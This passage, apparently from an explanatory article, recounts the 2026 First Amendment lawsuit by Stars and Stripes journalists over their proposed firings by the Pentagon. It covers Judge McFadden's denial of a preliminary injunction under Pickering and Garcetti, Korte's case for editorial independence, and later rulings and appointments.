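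The Justice Department gave a different timeline in response, according to Law&Crime's *Judge quickly turns down 'complaint' about Pentagon's 'cruel bait-and-switch'* (2026). The department said officials had made the decisions behind the notices three weeks before the carrier story appeared and had finished the notices five days before it. If those dates are right, the story cannot have caused the decision to fire Korte, though it could still have affected when officials acted. They would have decided about two weeks after the broadcast and then held the finished notices for two weeks. Korte said her lawyers considered the long wait unconventional.

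The government also argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no irreparable harm, because they were on paid administrative leave while the disciplinary process continued. The notices only proposed their separation, though many headlines had said the Pentagon had already fired them. At a hearing on August 28, the Pentagon agreed to hold off on dismissing them for one week, until September 4, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon hands Stars and Stripes journalists a one-week delay of dismissal*.

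### Judge McFadden's ruling

On September 4, Judge Trevor McFadden denied the plaintiffs a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have blocked the firings while the case went on. The plaintiffs had to show that they would probably win and that, without the injunction, they would suffer harm a later judgment could not repair, and McFadden found that they had shown neither.

The case depended on how far the First Amendment protects public employees' speech. The Supreme Court held in *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968) that employees who speak as citizens on matters of public concern have some protection, which courts weigh against the employer's interests. It held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that this protection does not cover what they say as part of their official duties.

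McFadden accepted that Korte and Slavin had spoken on matters of public concern. But they had given the interview about their work, in the paper's workspace and with approval, and their own declarations described their jobs in a way that made the interview look like part of them. He concluded that they had "pled themselves out of a preliminary injunction" because, on the evidence so far, they had probably spoken as employees and not as private citizens.

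This put Korte in an awkward position. She had publicly defended herself by saying that she only repeated official policy and that her bosses had praised her for it. That defense made the interview look more like official speech, which the First Amendment does not protect from an employer's discipline. McFadden wrote that the plaintiffs' real complaint seemed to be that they were "victims of a cruel bait-and-switch," fired for interviews in which they "largely toed the company line." He added that this did not "clearly offend the First Amendment," whatever else it might violate.

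The Reporters Committee had argued that Congress can create publicly funded news outlets whose journalists have full press freedom. It cited a 2020 decision in which the same court said that journalists at such outlets might qualify for the more protective *Pickering* test. A reporter's official duty is to publish what officials may not like, so a rule that leaves all official speech unprotected would leave her very little protection. McFadden did not think the argument justified an injunction.

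McFadden also rejected the claim that the firings would discourage others at the paper from speaking, and said that its editorial independence "is not at stake here" (Kunzelman, 2026, *Judge refuses to block Pentagon from firing Stars and Stripes staffers*). President Trump appointed McFadden, but the judge had ruled against the administration the year before, when he ordered the White House to restore the Associated Press's access to presidential events.

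The ruling allowed the Pentagon to go ahead with the firings but was not a final judgment on the First Amendment claim. It also did not establish that Korte had been insubordinate, that the Pentagon had followed its personnel rules or that the January repeal was lawful. McFadden wrote that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, might strengthen the plaintiffs' case. Internal messages could show, for example, when and why officials decided to fire Korte.

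### Korte on independence and public funding

Korte has openly argued for an independent military newspaper, though she is not known to have taken a side on the AI bills she covered. Her main argument is that readers must be able to trust the paper. She told NPR that service members and their families need to know that the news they get is true and free of government influence, and she told Maya Smith that people will not read something that feels like "another press release from the Pentagon." She said the paper had reassured her about its independence when she applied for the job.

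In an NPR interview, Danielle Kurtzleben asked Korte why the Pentagon should pay for reporting that could harm it. Korte answered that the paper's independence was written in statute and policy. That was only partly true by then, because the department had rescinded the main policy in January. She also argued that a government gains credibility by paying for independent reporting about itself, and that service members should be proud of that. She made the same case to her former teacher about PBS and Voice of America, describing public funding for independent media as a sign that the government "believes in their individual right to information."

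Months after the March memo took effect, Korte told Columbia Journalism Review that nobody at the paper had pressured her to censor herself or told her to write a story she considered inaccurate. Her account supports the Pentagon's statement that the paper kept its independence, at least in her case and until August. It also weakens any claim that she was rebelling against her employer.

When Kurtzleben asked whether the paper was still independent, Korte laughed and said it was "the kind of thing that needs to be proven." Two days later she told CBS News that independence "has to be instituted in practice," according to the headline of *Fired Stars and Stripes reporter says paper's editorial independence* (2026).

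### Since the ruling

The day after the ruling, Lederer said all three would keep fighting in court, according to Mediaite's *Ousted Stars and Stripes Publisher Lashes Out After Judge Sides with Pentagon*. One of their lawyers said they expected to win once they had the evidence from discovery.

A month later, on October 6, Amit Mehta, another judge in the same court, declined to reinstate the ombudsman, Jacqueline Smith, but let the lawsuit continue. Like McFadden, he concluded that the First Amendment did not protect something written as part of official duties. But he was reluctant to apply that rule to every journalist the government employs, because doing so would make the First Amendment "but a hollow promise for Stars and Stripes journalists." Mehta's view does not bind McFadden, but it is close to the Reporters Committee's argument, and Korte's lawyers could use it in her case.

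A week later the Pentagon named Christian Devine, a senior official in its public affairs office, as the paper's acting publisher (Fischer, Demarest and Falconer, 2026, *Pentagon names public affairs official Stars and Stripes acting publisher*). Devine was to keep working in public affairs while running the paper. Parnell said Devine would maintain the paper's editorial independence. Asked what would keep the two jobs separate, Parnell said only that Devine was expected to act in the best interest of both the paper and the department.

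As of early December 2026, there is no known report of an appeal, a further ruling in Korte's case, a final separation or a new job, so it is unclear whether she is still formally a Defense Department employee. In Maya Smith's September 1 article, Korte said she did not know what would come next but wanted to stay in journalism, "defense journalism specifically."
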